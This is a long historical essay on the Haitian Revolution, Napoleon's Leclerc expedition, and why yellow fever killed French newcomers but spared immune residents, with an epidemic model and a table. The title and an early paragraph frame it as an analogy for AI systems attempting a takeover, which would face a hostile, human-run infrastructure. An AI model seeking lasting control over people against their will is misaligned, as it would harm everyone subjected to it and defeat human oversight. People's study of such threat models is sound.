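# The Haitian Revolution, Yellow Fever and the Defeat of Napoleon's Army, and What They Suggest About AI

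## The colony, the revolution and the French invasion, 1791–1804

The Haitian Revolution was the uprising and series of wars through which the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, ended slavery there and later French rule. It began in August 1791 and ended on 1 January 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a general and former slave, declared the colony independent as Haiti. For its last two years, the revolution was a war against an army that Napoleon Bonaparte, then First Consul of France, had sent in December 1801 under his brother-in-law, General Victoire Leclerc. That army and its reinforcements are known as the Leclerc expedition, although Leclerc died in November 1802 and General Donatien de Rochambeau commanded it for its second year. By the end of 1803 most of its soldiers were dead, chiefly of yellow fever, which killed newcomers to the Caribbean and largely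 spared residents.

Saint-Domingue was a hostile environment for the French, meaning that its conditions harmed the invader far more than the defender, without the defender having to inflict the harm. AI systems attempting a takeover, which would mean gaining lasting control over people against their will, might face something comparable, since they depend on power stations, data centres and chip factories that people run. The comparison depends on an accurate account of the history, and disease was only one cause of the French defeat.

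### A sugar colony

Saint-Domingue covered the western third of Hispaniola, and the Spanish colony of Santo Domingo covered the rest. Planters grew sugar on the hot coastal plains and coffee on the slopes above them. In *Avengers of the New World*, a general history of the revolution, Dubois (2004) calls Saint-Domingue the most profitable slave colony in the world. In the introduction to *Lettres du Général Leclerc* (Leclerc and Roussier, 1937), an edition of the general's correspondence, Roussier attributes France's first place in colonial trade in 1789 to this one colony.

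Around 1790, roughly half a million people lived in the colony as slaves, and most of them had come from Africa. Whites and free people of colour numbered a few tens of thousands each. Many free people of colour had both European and African ancestors, and some owned slaves.

In the north of the colony, a broad plain lay behind the port of Cap Français, or Le Cap, now Cap-Haïtien. The Artibonite plain lay behind Saint-Marc and Gonaïves, the Cul-de-Sac plain behind Port-au-Prince, and a smaller one behind Les Cayes in the south. Mountains separated these lowlands and rose close behind them. An army that came by sea could therefore seize the towns and the best sugar land within days, but it would then occupy the hottest, lowest part of the country while its enemy held the hills.

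### Revolt, abolition and foreign armies

Colonial whites were the first to challenge Paris after 1789, because they wanted more control over their own affairs. Free people of colour demanded equality with them, which France granted in April 1792. The enslaved had already risen on the northern plain in August 1791, in what Dubois describes as the largest slave revolt in history and the only one that succeeded. The rebels were not yet fighting to leave France, whereas the slave owners were talking of autonomy and even independence.

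War in Europe led to the abolition of slavery in the colony. By 1793 France was fighting both Britain and Spain. Spain recruited rebel bands from across the border, and British troops landed on the coast, encouraged by exiled planters such as Pierre Malouet, who wanted London to restore the old order. The French Republic's commissioners in the colony, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, badly needed soldiers. They offered the insurgents freedom in return for military service, and in the second half of 1793 they abolished slavery altogether. On 4 February 1794 the Convention, the revolutionary parliament in Paris, confirmed the decision and extended it to every French colony. Abolition did not take effect in Martinique, which was under British occupation, or in Réunion and Mauritius, where the planters refused to apply it.

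Toussaint Louverture was one of the rebels in Spanish service. In May 1794 he changed sides and retook for the French Republic the places he had won for Spain, as Bar Shuali and Murgueitio Manrique recount in *La expedición del general Leclerc en Saint-Domingue (1802)* (2025). The British held much of the west and parts of the northern and southern peninsulas until 1798. When they left, Louverture was the most powerful man in the colony.

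### Louverture's government

Louverture had been a slave, gained his freedom before the revolution and then owned slaves himself. During the revolution he acquired several plantations. He was skilled at removing superiors and rivals. Girard (2011), in *Napoléon voulait-il rétablir l'esclavage en Haïti*, names several: Jean-Louis Villatte, a rival officer whom he exiled in 1796; the French agent Gabriel d'Hédouville, whom he drove out; and Hédouville's successor, Philippe Roume, whom he eventually locked in a chicken coop. In 1799 he went to war with André Rigaud, a general of mixed descent who controlled the south. To win British support, he warned the governor of Jamaica that France was planning a slave revolt there. Rigaud lost and went into exile in France with his followers, several of whom later returned with Leclerc.

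The colony that Louverture now governed had abolished slavery but still depended on exporting plantation crops, so he relied on compulsory labour. The commissioners who freed the slaves had already made them "cultivators". Cultivators had a right to pay and decent treatment and could change plantation when a contract ran out, but they could not move to town or farm plots of their own. Louverture made the system harsher by tying them to one plantation for life and cutting their pay. He put Dessalines in charge of inspecting the estates and punishing those who would not work, which Dessalines did with extreme severity.

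Historians offer several reasons why Louverture, a former slave, kept the plantation system. In Dubois's sympathetic reading, Louverture thought emancipation could survive only if the plantations did, and he encouraged white planters to return for the same reason. The Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James argued in the 1930s that exports brought in money that Louverture could use to defend the colony's autonomy. Girard accepts that Louverture was balancing ideals against economic need, but adds that he was by now a large planter with an interest of his own. Many cultivators clearly hated the arrangement, and Forsdick, a professor of French, notes a series of revolts against it. In the autumn of 1801 cultivators near Le Cap rose up, intending to kill the white planters. Louverture crushed the rising and had his own nephew, General Moïse, shot for supporting it. When the French invaded a few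 months later, he therefore had less popular support than his record as a liberator would suggest.

Toussaint Louverture took two further steps in 1801 that brought him into open conflict with Paris. In January he occupied Santo Domingo, which Spain had ceded to France in 1795, against Napoleon's express orders. In July he issued a constitution that made him governor for life. It abolished slavery and kept the colony nominally French, but he had not asked France for permission. He sent Napoleon a printed copy with Charles Humbert de Vincent, an engineer officer, who told him that a handwritten one would have been more fitting because a printed law looked like an accomplished fact.

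### Why France could send an army, and why it did

For most of the 1790s, France could hardly consider an invasion because the British navy kept French fleets away from the Caribbean. On 1 October 1801, Britain and France signed preliminaries of peace, which became the Treaty of Amiens the following March. Napoleon immediately asked London whether he could send a fleet to Saint-Domingue, and the British agreed. Some in Britain, including the abolitionist James Stephen, thought it useful for France to break the power of an armed black colony next to Jamaica. Stephen feared what France could do in the Caribbean with Louverture's soldiers on its side. In a letter of 18 November 1801, which survives in translation as *The Expedition to Saint-Domingue*, Napoleon told Louverture that peace now allowed the government to attend to the colony.

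The peace explains the timing of the expedition, but Napoleon's motive is harder to explain because he had leaned against an invasion for two years. Girard traces how his plans changed. In December 1799 Napoleon considered sending a fleet, but within days he decided to send three agents instead. In 1800 he told his Council of State that free blacks might make less sugar than slaves but would serve France as soldiers. On 4 March 1801 he signed, but never sent, a letter promoting Louverture to captain general, with the idea that the colony's army might one day attack British possessions. By 4 May he had struck Louverture off the list of officers and ordered 3,600 men to assemble at Brest, who became the core of the later expedition.

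In between, the murder of Tsar Paul in March had ended Russian plans to attack British India, which made a simultaneous attack on Jamaica much less attractive. Britain had made its first peace overtures. Two letters had arrived in which Louverture reported that he had arrested Roume, France's representative, and invaded Santo Domingo. Over the summer it became clear that France had lost Egypt, which Napoleon had once hoped would replace Saint-Domingue. Then Vincent landed in France with the constitution.

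On this account, Napoleon invaded because he believed that Louverture was about to take the colony out of the empire with British and American help. Other historians put more weight on profit. *Una empresa colonial fallida* (von Grafenstein, 2025), a survey of French, Haitian and English-language accounts of the expedition, discusses Thomas Ott's 1973 history. Ott saw Saint-Domingue as the intended economic center of a new western empire, with Louisiana supplying its food. General Pamphile de Lacroix, who served under Leclerc and published his memoirs in 1819, also cited the wish to take the colony's trade back from American merchants. These aims are broadly compatible, since France would lose the colony's sugar and coffee if the colony left the empire.

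The popular explanation, that exiled planters pushed Napoleon into the expedition, is weaker. It comes partly from Napoleon, who blamed the planters' clamour when he was a prisoner on St Helena and had good reason to share the blame. The planters also disagreed among themselves. When the navy ministry asked for advice after Napoleon took power, two former planters opposed an expedition because they thought slavery could not be restored. Two of the deputies who had persuaded the Convention to abolish slavery supported an expedition because they distrusted Louverture.

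Vincent also argued against the invasion. According to Lacroix, he warned Napoleon that it would hand France's navy and its best troops over to the English and to the climate of Saint-Domingue. Napoleon banished him to Elba.

### Did Napoleon mean to restore slavery?

France restored slavery in Guadeloupe, where it had also been abolished, in 1802–03. Historians have disagreed about whether Leclerc sailed with orders to do the same in Saint-Domingue. Many, from the Haitian Thomas Madiou in the 1840s to James in the 1930s, have written that he did, and Aspects of History's *Napoleon's Brush With 'Black Spartacus'* repeats the view for general readers. The French historian Pierre Pluchon rejected it. He saw Napoleon as a pragmatist who first tried to work with Louverture, sent the army as a last resort to save French authority, and had no commitment to slavery when the fleet sailed. The Haitian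 historians Claude and Marcel Auguste disputed this, and in 1994 David Geggus, a leading specialist on the revolution, described the question as still hotly controversial.

Dubois takes a position between them. In von Grafenstein's summary, Dubois holds that Napoleon was ambivalent, was ready to accept some compromise regime at the end of 1801, and moved towards restoring slavery when he learned that Louverture was resisting. Dubois also leaves open the possibility that Napoleon and Leclerc had settled the matter earlier in conversation and put nothing on paper.

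Girard's view is close to Pluchon's, and he supports it with documents. Napoleon's public promises of freedom prove little, since they were obviously useful to him. But in a private letter to his foreign minister, Talleyrand, he said the aim was to destroy "the government of the blacks" in Saint-Domingue rather than to serve commerce or finance. In his secret instructions to Leclerc, he ruled out putting free men back in irons and referred to "free cultivators". He had also said more than once that he would govern each colony according to its circumstances, keeping liberty where it already existed and slavery where it had survived. Once in charge, Leclerc issued a labour code that he admitted copying almost entirely from Louverture's.

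Nearly all the evidence that Napoleon meant to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue dates from after the fleet had sailed. Girard himself mentions a private letter in which Napoleon toyed with re-enslaving the people freed by the law of 1794. In the early summer of 1802 the navy minister, Denis Decrès, wrote to Leclerc that a moment would come to return black people to their "original condition", though he left the decision to Leclerc. In July Napoleon told his commanders in Guadeloupe and Guiana to restore slavery at the first opportunity. He wrote nothing of the kind to Leclerc that month, but pressed him to deport the black generals.

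A firm decision for slavery in the autumn of 1801 therefore looks unlikely, unless it was only spoken, but that does not amount to a commitment to freedom. Leclerc had orders to disarm the population and deport the senior black officers. The 20,000 black soldiers under those officers were the main reason so many of Napoleon's advisers thought slavery impossible to restore. With them gone, the promise would have rested on French goodwill alone. Girard thinks that a complete French victory would probably have led back to slavery, as it did in Guadeloupe. Age of Revolutions' *Haiti and the Colonial Predicament of Language in Zamoyski's Napoleon, A Life* (2019) criticises a recent biographer for treating the expedition as purely a matter of regaining control. Louverture's constitution had abolished slavery in the same text that made him governor, so overthrowing his government would reopen the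 question of emancipation, whatever anyone secretly intended.

### The two armies

In 1802 France was the leading land power. Its armies had driven Austria out of the war, Russia had left the coalition, and no state in continental Europe was still fighting it. Britain was stronger at sea, and the French reached the Caribbean only because Britain let them.

The expedition was the largest to leave Europe under Napoleon's rule. In an article on its naval side, Girard counts 32 ships of the line and 22 frigates. The number of soldiers depends on which ships and reinforcements are included. Lacroix gave 10,500 fighting men for the ships that gathered in the Bay of Biscay in December 1801, and Jean-Baptiste Lemonnier-Delafosse, who sailed as a novice seaman, gave 11,200 for the Atlantic ports of Brest, Lorient and Rochefort. Girard puts the whole armada, from seven ports, at 21,000. Reinforcements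 kept arriving, and Leclerc and Roussier put the number of men who landed during Leclerc's months in command at 35,000. Bar Shuali and Murgueitio Manrique report estimates of the expeditionary army ranging from 20,000 to 56,000.

The core of this force was as good as any infantry of its day. Its regiments had fought on the Rhine, in the Alps and in Italy, and some had fought in Egypt. A battle fleet's guns supported them when they landed. Later reinforcements were more mixed and included Polish and Dutch units.

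Louverture's regular force, the colonial army, had about 20,000 men, most of them black, and roughly matched the first French wave in numbers. It was organized in half-brigades on the French model, and its men had up to ten years' experience of fighting at home against Spanish, British and southern troops. Charles Mackenzie, Britain's first consul in Haiti, wrote that its soldiers could choose between obedience and death. American merchants had sold Louverture weapons in exchange for coffee and other crops. Outside the regular army, many cultivators owned muskets, and both Sonthonax and Louverture had told them that these were the only guarantee of their freedom.

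Louverture's defence was politically weak because his generals each held a district and would have to decide separately whether to fight. Henri Christophe held Le Cap, Dessalines the west, Jacques Maurepas the north-west, Jean-Joseph Laplume the south, and Louverture's brother Paul Santo Domingo. The French had brought officers of colour, among them Rigaud and Alexandre Pétion, who wanted revenge for the southern war, but Napoleon did not trust them. According to Madiou, Leclerc had orders to send them to Madagascar if Louverture surrendered without fighting.

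Napoleon's plan had three stages, which he expected to take three months in all. The Haitian Revolution, an online chronology, reports that Leclerc was to spend 15 to 20 days assuring the inhabitants of his peaceful intentions while he occupied the ports, then make war on any generals who resisted, and finally disarm the whole black and mixed-race population. The first three months went roughly as Napoleon intended, and by May 1802 Louverture and all his senior generals had submitted. The Indigenous Army that won the war in 1803 was a different force from the one that lost in the spring of 1802. Dessalines commanded it, and it combined veterans of the colonial army with mixed-race officers such as Pétion who had landed with the French.

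### Chronology, 1802–1804

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 1802 | The French fleet reaches Samaná Bay, at the eastern end of Hispaniola |
| Early February 1802 | Christophe burns Le Cap and withdraws; French troops land there and at Port-au-Prince, Fort-Dauphin and Santo Domingo |
| 17 February 1802 | Leclerc begins his advance into the interior |
| March 1802 | The French take the fort of Crête-à-Pierrot after a siege |
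| March 1802 | France and Britain sign the Treaty of Amiens |
| Late April 1802 | The yellow fever epidemic begins |
| May 1802 | Louverture agrees to a ceasefire |
| 20 May 1802 | France passes a law that keeps slavery in the colonies where it still exists |
| June 1802 | Leclerc arrests Louverture, deports him to France and starts to disarm the population |
| August 1802 | News of events in Guadeloupe reaches Saint-Domingue; revolt spreads |
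| October 1802 | Pétion, Dessalines and Christophe turn against the French |
| 2 November 1802 | Leclerc dies of yellow fever; Rochambeau succeeds him |
| April 1803 | Louverture dies in prison at the Fort de Joux, in the Jura mountains |
| May 1803 | Britain and France return to war |
| 18 November 1803 | Dessalines defeats the French at Vertières, outside Le Cap |
| Late November 1803 | Rochambeau gives up Le Cap |
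| 1 January 1804 | Dessalines declares the independence of Haiti |

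## Why yellow fever killed newcomers and spared residents

When the epidemic broke out in late April 1802, French soldiers and the people of Saint-Domingue lived in the same towns, and the same mosquitoes bit them. The soldiers died in great numbers, while few residents fell ill. The reason was differential immunity, a difference between two populations in the share of people protected against a disease. Most adults who had grown up in the Caribbean or West Africa had already had yellow fever, often without noticing, and nobody catches it twice. Most soldiers from Europe had never had it, so they were non-immune and could catch it and pass it on.

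### From one patient to the next

Yellow fever comes from a virus that attacks the liver and kidneys. Chippaux and Chippaux (2018), in *Yellow fever in Africa and the Americas*, trace the virus to Africa about 3,000 years ago and think mosquitoes on ships carried it from there across the Atlantic.

In Caribbean towns, the yellow fever virus passed between people only through the bites of female *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, which need blood to produce eggs. A mosquito picks up the virus by biting a patient in the first three days of illness, when the blood contains enough of it. The virus then multiplies inside the mosquito for about 12 days before her bite can infect anyone. The next victim falls ill three to six days after being bitten. The cycle from one patient to the next therefore takes two or three weeks, though heat can shorten it because the virus develops faster in warm mosquitoes.

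An army could thus spend weeks in a port before the fever became visible. In *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, a study of the British occupation force, Geggus (1979) uses these intervals to examine a claim by colonists that sick reinforcements from Martinique had brought the disease to Port-au-Prince in June 1794. Infected mosquitoes on the ships could have caused illness ashore within three to six days, but the sick soldiers themselves would have taken about two weeks to start an outbreak.

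A severe attack begins with exhaustion, a sudden headache and a burning fever. Vomiting follows, and the pulse slows while the temperature stays high. Some patients turn yellow or become delirious. In the last stages they bleed and vomit partly digested blood, which looks like coffee grounds. The historian J. R. McNeill, whose *Mosquito Empires* (2010) set out the role of mosquito-borne diseases in Caribbean warfare, points out in *Mosquito Revolutions* (2013) that this symptom helps historians because witnesses tended to write it down. It is still hard to be certain what caused any single death in 1802, since severe malaria and hepatitis can look much the same. The evidence for yellow fever is better for whole epidemics, where historians can also see who fell ill, where and in which months.

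Estimates of case fatality, the share of people with the disease who die from it, vary widely. Geggus says it is usually under 10 per cent, though losses of over 50 per cent have been recorded. Espinosa, in *The Question of Racial Immunity to Yellow Fever in History and Historiography*, gives about 20 per cent for major epidemics in the United States. In Lisbon in 1857, the authorities recorded 13,757 cases and 5,652 deaths, or 41 per cent (Bates, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial and social determinants of the 1857 yellow fever epidemic in Lisbon*). Some of this variation is probably because mild cases pass for ordinary fevers, and counting only the obviously sick makes the disease look deadlier than it is. But soldiers on Caribbean expeditions did fare worse than most patients. Espinosa mentions their age, the lack of care, food and water, and the likelihood that they had several diseases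 at once.

Age matters because young children usually have the infection so lightly that nobody recognises it. Espinosa reports that in Barcelona in 1870, children between one and ten died at less than a tenth of the rate of adults between 21 and 50. It is safer to describe yellow fever as dangerous to adults in general, and therefore to soldiers, than to single out young adults as most at risk, as McNeill does. In Lisbon, people in their twenties accounted for the most deaths, but the risk per person was highest between the ages of 51 and 60, and the fever killed 17 per cent of the city's men in that age group.

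Surviving a yellow fever infection, whether severe or too mild to notice, gives a person lifelong protection, called acquired immunity. Where the virus circulates constantly, people therefore become immune as children, with little harm, and the adult population looks naturally resistant. People around the Caribbean called yellow fever the stranger's disease.

Residents did not always understand this. In 1794 some colonists in Saint-Domingue insisted that yellow fever had never been seen there before, although they were plainly immune to it. Geggus finds the same odd combination of denial and immunity in 1729 at Cartagena, on the coast of what is now Colombia. The Saint-Domingue colonists had invited the British in and did not want to seem to have led them somewhere known to be deadly. But they may have been sincere, if they had all had the fever as small children, or soon after arriving,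 in a form that no one thought worth naming. Refugees from Saint-Domingue, or mosquitoes on their ships, started the great Philadelphia epidemic of 1793, but the refugees rarely caught the fever.

The colony's African-born majority had generally acquired immunity before they arrived, though not everyone born in Africa was immune. Espinosa cites a shipload of black recruits from Sierra Leone who suffered a yellow fever epidemic after landing in Barbados in 1815, so they had evidently not been exposed to the virus as children. Nobody could test for immunity in 1802, so the claim that most residents had it is inferred from who fell ill and who did not.

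### A mosquito of ports and water jars

*Aedes aegypti* depends on people more than almost any other mosquito. It prefers human blood and lays its eggs in artificial containers such as jars, barrels, cisterns and wells, where most other species use puddles and swamps. According to McNeill, it prefers temperatures of 85 to 95°F (about 29 to 35°C). It also stays close to where it hatched. Geggus says it rarely travels more than 100 metres, and Bates and colleagues use an average of 106 metres, from an analysis of 27 studies. Wind can carry it several times as far.

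An outbreak therefore moves from house to house. The first recorded patient in Lisbon in 1857 was a customs worker who handled luggage and cargo from ships. The second lived next to customs employees, and the third lived in the same building as the first. The parishes with significantly high mortality were near the waterfront, and hills seem to have shielded one large neighbourhood to the west.

Ports suited the mosquito because they stored so much water for residents and departing ships. The insects could also breed during a voyage in the ships' own water barrels. The war cut off Port-au-Prince's water supply for much of the British occupation, so its people and garrison relied more on storage vessels. Geggus considers this highly significant, since urban water shortages are known to multiply *Aedes*. Two army doctors who served there, Robert Jackson and Hector McLean, noticed that the fever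 occurred mostly in the ports and mainly between May and November. Exceptions included the inland town of Mirebalais, where Geggus finds yellow fever in its most virulent form.

An invading army from overseas needed the ports to land supplies and reinforcements, so it had to put its non-immune men where mosquitoes were most numerous.

McNeill argues that sugar had made the whole region more dangerous. Planters cut down forests, which left fewer birds to eat adult mosquitoes. Cane juice fed the mosquitoes and lengthened their lives, and older mosquitoes are more dangerous because they have had more chances to bite someone infected. Each large plantation also owned thousands of clay pots for crystallising sugar, which sat unused for most of the year and filled with rain. Finally, exporting sugar required port towns with plenty of stored water.

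He acknowledges that much of this is inference. He compares it to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its effects, and admits that he has virtually no evidence for some of it. Seventeenth-century writers did notice the loss of birds, but the effect of cane juice on the lifespan of mosquitoes in colonial Saint-Domingue is a reasonable guess based on mosquito biology.

The guesswork matters less for 1802 than it might seem, because if the fever kept mostly to the ports, the pots on the plantations can have infected only a minority of the soldiers. The links between sugar, ports and stored water are also the best supported part of the argument. Sugar also required slaves, and Geggus thinks that slave ships kept the disease going by regularly bringing infected mosquitoes from West Africa. The virus had few other ways to persist on the islands, since the monkeys that harbour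 it elsewhere did not live in the West Indies outside Trinidad. Geggus also wrote that the virus cannot pass from mosquito to mosquito, but later research reviewed by Chippaux and Chippaux found that a female can pass it to her eggs and that the eggs survive for months without water. The virus could therefore have outlasted a dry season in the colony more easily than Geggus assumed.

### How malaria differed

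Malaria was the other major fever in the Caribbean, and people at the time often confused it with yellow fever. It is caused by a parasite, and the *Anopheles* mosquitoes that carry it breed in swamps and standing water, so it was mainly a rural disease. It kills a smaller share of its victims than yellow fever does. McNeill gives about 10 per cent for the most dangerous form, *falciparum*, and about 1 per cent for the more common *vivax*.

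Malaria also leaves much weaker protection. A person can have it dozens of times, and each bout adds some resistance without ever making it complete. Geggus estimates that in the West Indies useful protection took several years to build up. He uses this difference to explain why, in the British returns for the summer of 1794, troops who had already served in Jamaica had fewer sick and dead at Port-au-Prince, where yellow fever was raging, than in the supposedly healthier outposts. Many of them had probably had yellow fever and were now immune, but they could still catch malaria, which was more common outside the town.

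Malaria resistance can also be inherited. People who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which is common in parts of Africa, have about 90 per cent less risk of severe *falciparum* malaria, according to the research that Espinosa summarises. Many people of African descent also lack a molecule on their red blood cells that the *vivax* parasite uses to enter, as *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* explains. The people of Saint-Domingue thus had an advantage over Europeans against both diseases. Their resistance to malaria was only partial, so they continued to fall ill with it, whereas immunity to yellow fever protected an adult completely.

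### Why a large army was in more danger than a small one

Europeans had been arriving in Saint-Domingue for decades before the revolution, but few garrison soldiers died in peacetime. Geggus attributes this to newcomers arriving a few at a time and settling among a largely immune population. A growing number also went to work on coffee estates in the mountains, far from the infected ports. But war packed thousands of non-immune men into a port at once.

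Immune residents protect the people around them who lack immunity, because a mosquito cannot pass the virus on by biting someone who is immune. As the immune share of the population falls, there are more newcomers to infect and each is more likely to be infected. Geggus calls the relation between immunity and infection "more geometric than arithmetic".

A made-up town shows how this works. Suppose that one case of yellow fever would infect five other people if nobody were immune. Epidemiologists call this figure the basic reproduction number. If only some people are non-immune, one case infects on average

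5 × (non-immune share of the population).

The town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 90 per cent are immune. One case then infects 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 others, so each round of infection is half the size of the one before and the outbreak dies out. Then 8,000 non-immune soldiers land. The town now holds 18,000 people, of whom 9,000 are non-immune, so one case infects 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 others. With 15 days per round, a single case would lead to about 1,500 new cases in the eighth round, four months later, if the non-immune share of the population did not fall.

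The outbreak grows once more than a fifth of the people are non-immune, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. This town reaches that point when about 1,250 soldiers have landed. The table shows the same town with landings of different sizes. Its last two columns use the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of people each case infects at the start and z is the share of non-immune people who eventually catch the disease.

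| Soldiers landed | Non-immune share | People infected by one case | Non-immunes eventually infected | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5 | A handful | A handful |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.9 | A handful | A handful |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.25 | 37% | 1,100 |
| 4,000 | 36% | 1.8 | 73% | 3,600 |
| 8,000 | 50% | 2.5 | 89% | 8,000 |

Doubling the force from 2,000 to 4,000 men more than triples the infections. A commander who had seen 1,000 men come through a season safely would have had no warning that 8,000 would fare much worse.

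Five is near the middle of the published estimates. Bates and colleagues estimate about 5 for Lisbon, where almost nobody was immune. They also cite a review with an average of 4.81, which includes studies of New Orleans and Memphis in 1878 that range from 2.38 to 11. *Spread of yellow fever virus outbreak in Angola* (Kraemer, Faria and colleagues, 2017) gives 4.8 for the Angolan outbreak of 2015–16, in which cases at first doubled every six days. However, only about 63 per cent of people in the capital, Luanda, were unprotected when that outbreak began, and 4.8 divided by 0.63 is 7.6. Estimates for Luanda that allow for earlier immunity range from 7.6 to 11.3, according to *Modelling the effective reproduction number of vector-borne diseases* (Zhao, Musa and colleagues, 2020). *Preventing yellow fever epidemics in Asian megacities* mentions a study that allowed for values as high as 90,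 although its authors expected most epidemics to be much closer to 1.

The exact figure is therefore unknown, and it must have varied from town to town and month to month. But in the example, the arrival of 8,000 soldiers turns a dying outbreak into a growing one at any value between 2 and 10. Above 10, even a town that was 90 per cent immune would have had epidemics without any soldiers.

Zhao and colleagues caution that this calculation depends on how a generation of infection is counted. Some researchers count the journey from person to mosquito to person as one generation, and others count it as two. Multiplying by the non-immune share is correct only under the first convention. Under the second, one has to multiply by the square root of the share. If the 5 followed the second convention, a full round would produce 25 cases in a non-immune population, and the town would have had a growing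 outbreak before anyone landed. In Luanda, the wrong formula gave 0.9 for April 2016, which should have meant that the epidemic was over, but a second wave was under way. The estimates for Lisbon and Angola both count from one patient to the next, as the example requires.

The example also assumes that the number of mosquitoes grows with the number of people. If 8,000 men arrived and the number of mosquitoes stayed the same, the bites would be spread over 18,000 people instead of 10,000. One case would then infect about 1.4 others, and the epidemic would reach about half of the non-immunes. But soldiers need water, and more stored water means more mosquitoes, so the result for a real garrison was probably somewhere between the two.

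The least realistic assumption is that everybody in town is equally likely to infect everybody else. For Lisbon, with a reproduction number of 5 and hardly any immunity, the equation predicts that 99 per cent of the city would catch the disease, but Bates and colleagues estimate that between 10.3 and 13.5 per cent did. Mild cases went unrecorded, the mosquitoes stayed near the port, and colder weather ended the epidemic within months. The totals in the table are best read as upper limits for a whole town.

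The simple model works much better close to the source of the outbreak. In Sé, the first Lisbon parish to be infected, 213 of every 1,000 inhabitants died. If case fatality there matched the city's, about half the parish fell ill. Soldiers quartered together in a Caribbean port lived in conditions more like those in Sé than in Lisbon as a whole. Most of their neighbours were not immune, and there was no winter to end an epidemic.

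### Was the immunity inherited?

Most people who escaped the fever in 1802 were black, and most who died of it were white. Many observers concluded that Africans were immune by nature, and several modern historians have agreed that people of West African descent inherit some resistance. McNeill thought so too. He considered it almost certain in 1999 and wrote in *Mosquito Empires* that such immunity "probably does exist", but in his 2013 lecture he said, "Now, I think probably not."

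Espinosa argues that historians should drop the idea altogether. She first denies that doctors of the time agreed on it. Robert Jackson wrote in 1791 that black people who came straight from Africa never caught yellow fever in the Caribbean, but that those who came from Europe or the northern parts of America could. Acquired immunity would produce exactly this pattern. On Gorée, an island off Senegal, the fever returned in 1830 after more than half a century and struck down many black and mixed-race inhabitants. When it came back seven years later, they seemed completely immune.

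Almost every black newcomer to the Caribbean had grown up with the virus and almost every white newcomer had not, so comparing their death rates there cannot show whether black people inherited immunity. Espinosa therefore looks at places where black residents had no such history. One was Philadelphia, which by 1793 had been free of yellow fever for three decades. The physician Benjamin Rush had read that black people could not catch the disease and urged them to nurse the sick. Two black ministers, Absalom Jones and Richard Allen, later used burial records to count about 240 black deaths, nearly 10 per cent of the 2,489 black residents recorded in the 1790 census. In the city as a whole, 4,041 people died out of a population of 54,391, or between 7 and 8 per cent. Neither percentage is exact, since many people had fled, but there is no sign that black residents were protected.

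For New Orleans in 1853, Espinosa relies on a study of burials by the economists Jonathan Pritchett and Insan Tunalı. They did not know how many people had stayed in the city, so they compared the share of each group's deaths that came from yellow fever, allowing for age and sex. They found no statistical difference between African Americans and whites born in New Orleans. Deaths among whites born elsewhere were five to 18 times as likely to be from yellow fever, a pattern explained by being a newcomer rather than by race.

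Neither set of records shows how many people fell ill, so black patients might still have had milder attacks, as Rush thought. *History of the Epidemic Yellow Fever at New Orleans, La., in 1853* quotes a local doctor, Fenner, who said that black residents new to the fever caught it as commonly as whites, "though not so severely". *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* describes recent work on nineteenth-century American epidemics, which found that between 25.0 and 72.5 per cent of white patients died, compared with between 1.1 and 14.1 per cent of black patients.

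Espinosa answers with modern epidemics in West Africa, where inherited resistance ought to be strongest. In Ghana between 1977 and 1983, 394 of 1,195 people with symptoms died, or a third. About one in five patients died in The Gambia in 1978–79, and half died in Mali in 1987. These rates are at least as high as the roughly 20 per cent she gives for the United States. The comparison is rough because health services today, like doctors in the past, may miss mild cases, and missing them raises the recorded fatality rate. But the African figures do rule out the strong claim that Africans hardly ever die of yellow fever. The gap between black and white patients in the American records is harder to dismiss. Espinosa notes that white doctors rarely attended black patients and often assumed that deaths they had not seen had not happened. The low figures for black patients are therefore suspect,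 but not proven wrong.

Advocates of inherited immunity also argue that because Africans evolved resistance to malaria, they should have evolved resistance to yellow fever, which has been in Africa for thousands of years. Espinosa's best argument is her reply that the two diseases affect children differently. Malaria kills mainly small children, so a child with a protective gene is more likely to grow up and pass it on. Where yellow fever is always present, it hardly harms children, and they are immune by adulthood. A protective gene would help only in unusual circumstances, such as when adults moved into an infected area, and their children would no longer benefit from it. Geneticists have found no such gene. They have found inherited resistance to related viruses in mice and genetic differences in people's susceptibility to dengue, as *Is There a Risk of Yellow Fever Virus Transmission*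 reports, so a small effect remains possible.

The history of the Leclerc expedition does not depend on inherited immunity. McNeill said in 2010 that his argument did not require it, and Geggus's evidence from the 1790s supports him. Whites who were born in the West Indies or had lived there for a long time suffered little more from yellow fever than the black population did. They had no African ancestry to protect them, but they shared a disease environment with their black neighbours.

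Because this immunity was acquired rather than inherited, French soldiers could gain it too. A soldier who recovered was as safe from yellow fever as any resident, and a regiment that lasted long enough would consist mostly of men who had recovered. But Leclerc replaced his losses with fresh troops from Europe, and each new contingent was as vulnerable as the first.

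## How many soldiers died, and of what

Writers on these epidemics often confuse case fatality, the share of patients who die, with mortality, the share of the whole force that dies in a stated period. If 500 men in a regiment of 1,000 catch yellow fever and 100 of them die, the case fatality is 20 per cent and the regiment's mortality from the fever is 10 per cent. Because nobody catches yellow fever twice, a force's mortality from it cannot exceed the case fatality.

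Geggus's figure of under 10 per cent and Espinosa's of about 20 per cent are death rates among patients. McNeill mentions 50, 70 and 80 per cent, but for "affected populations", so these are probably mortality figures, which count deaths as a share of everyone, sick or not, although he offers them as evidence of how dangerous the disease is to catch. *The 1802 Saint-Domingue Yellow Fever Epidemic and the Louisiana Purchase* (2013) puts case fatality among British troops in the West Indies as high as 70 per cent. Some British regiments lost about that share of all their men, so this figure may also be mortality mislabelled as case fatality.

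At a case fatality of 20 per cent, four-fifths of an army would survive yellow fever even if every man caught it. The British and French armies in Saint-Domingue both lost well over half their men. Either soldiers with yellow fever died far more often than other patients, or other diseases also killed many soldiers. The British records, which are better than the French, suggest both.

### The British army, 1793–98

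Geggus worked from the returns that regiments and garrisons sent to the War Office, so he could follow a regiment month by month and calculate how many of its men died. The first British troops landed in September 1793, and nine months later there were nearly 4,000. Few died at first. It was the healthy season, most of the men had already spent at least a year in the West Indies, and many served at Jérémie, a breezy town on high ground. By 4 June 1794 about 14 per cent of the soldiers sent from Jamaica had died. Then new regiments from Europe captured Port-au-Prince, and the fever broke out among them.

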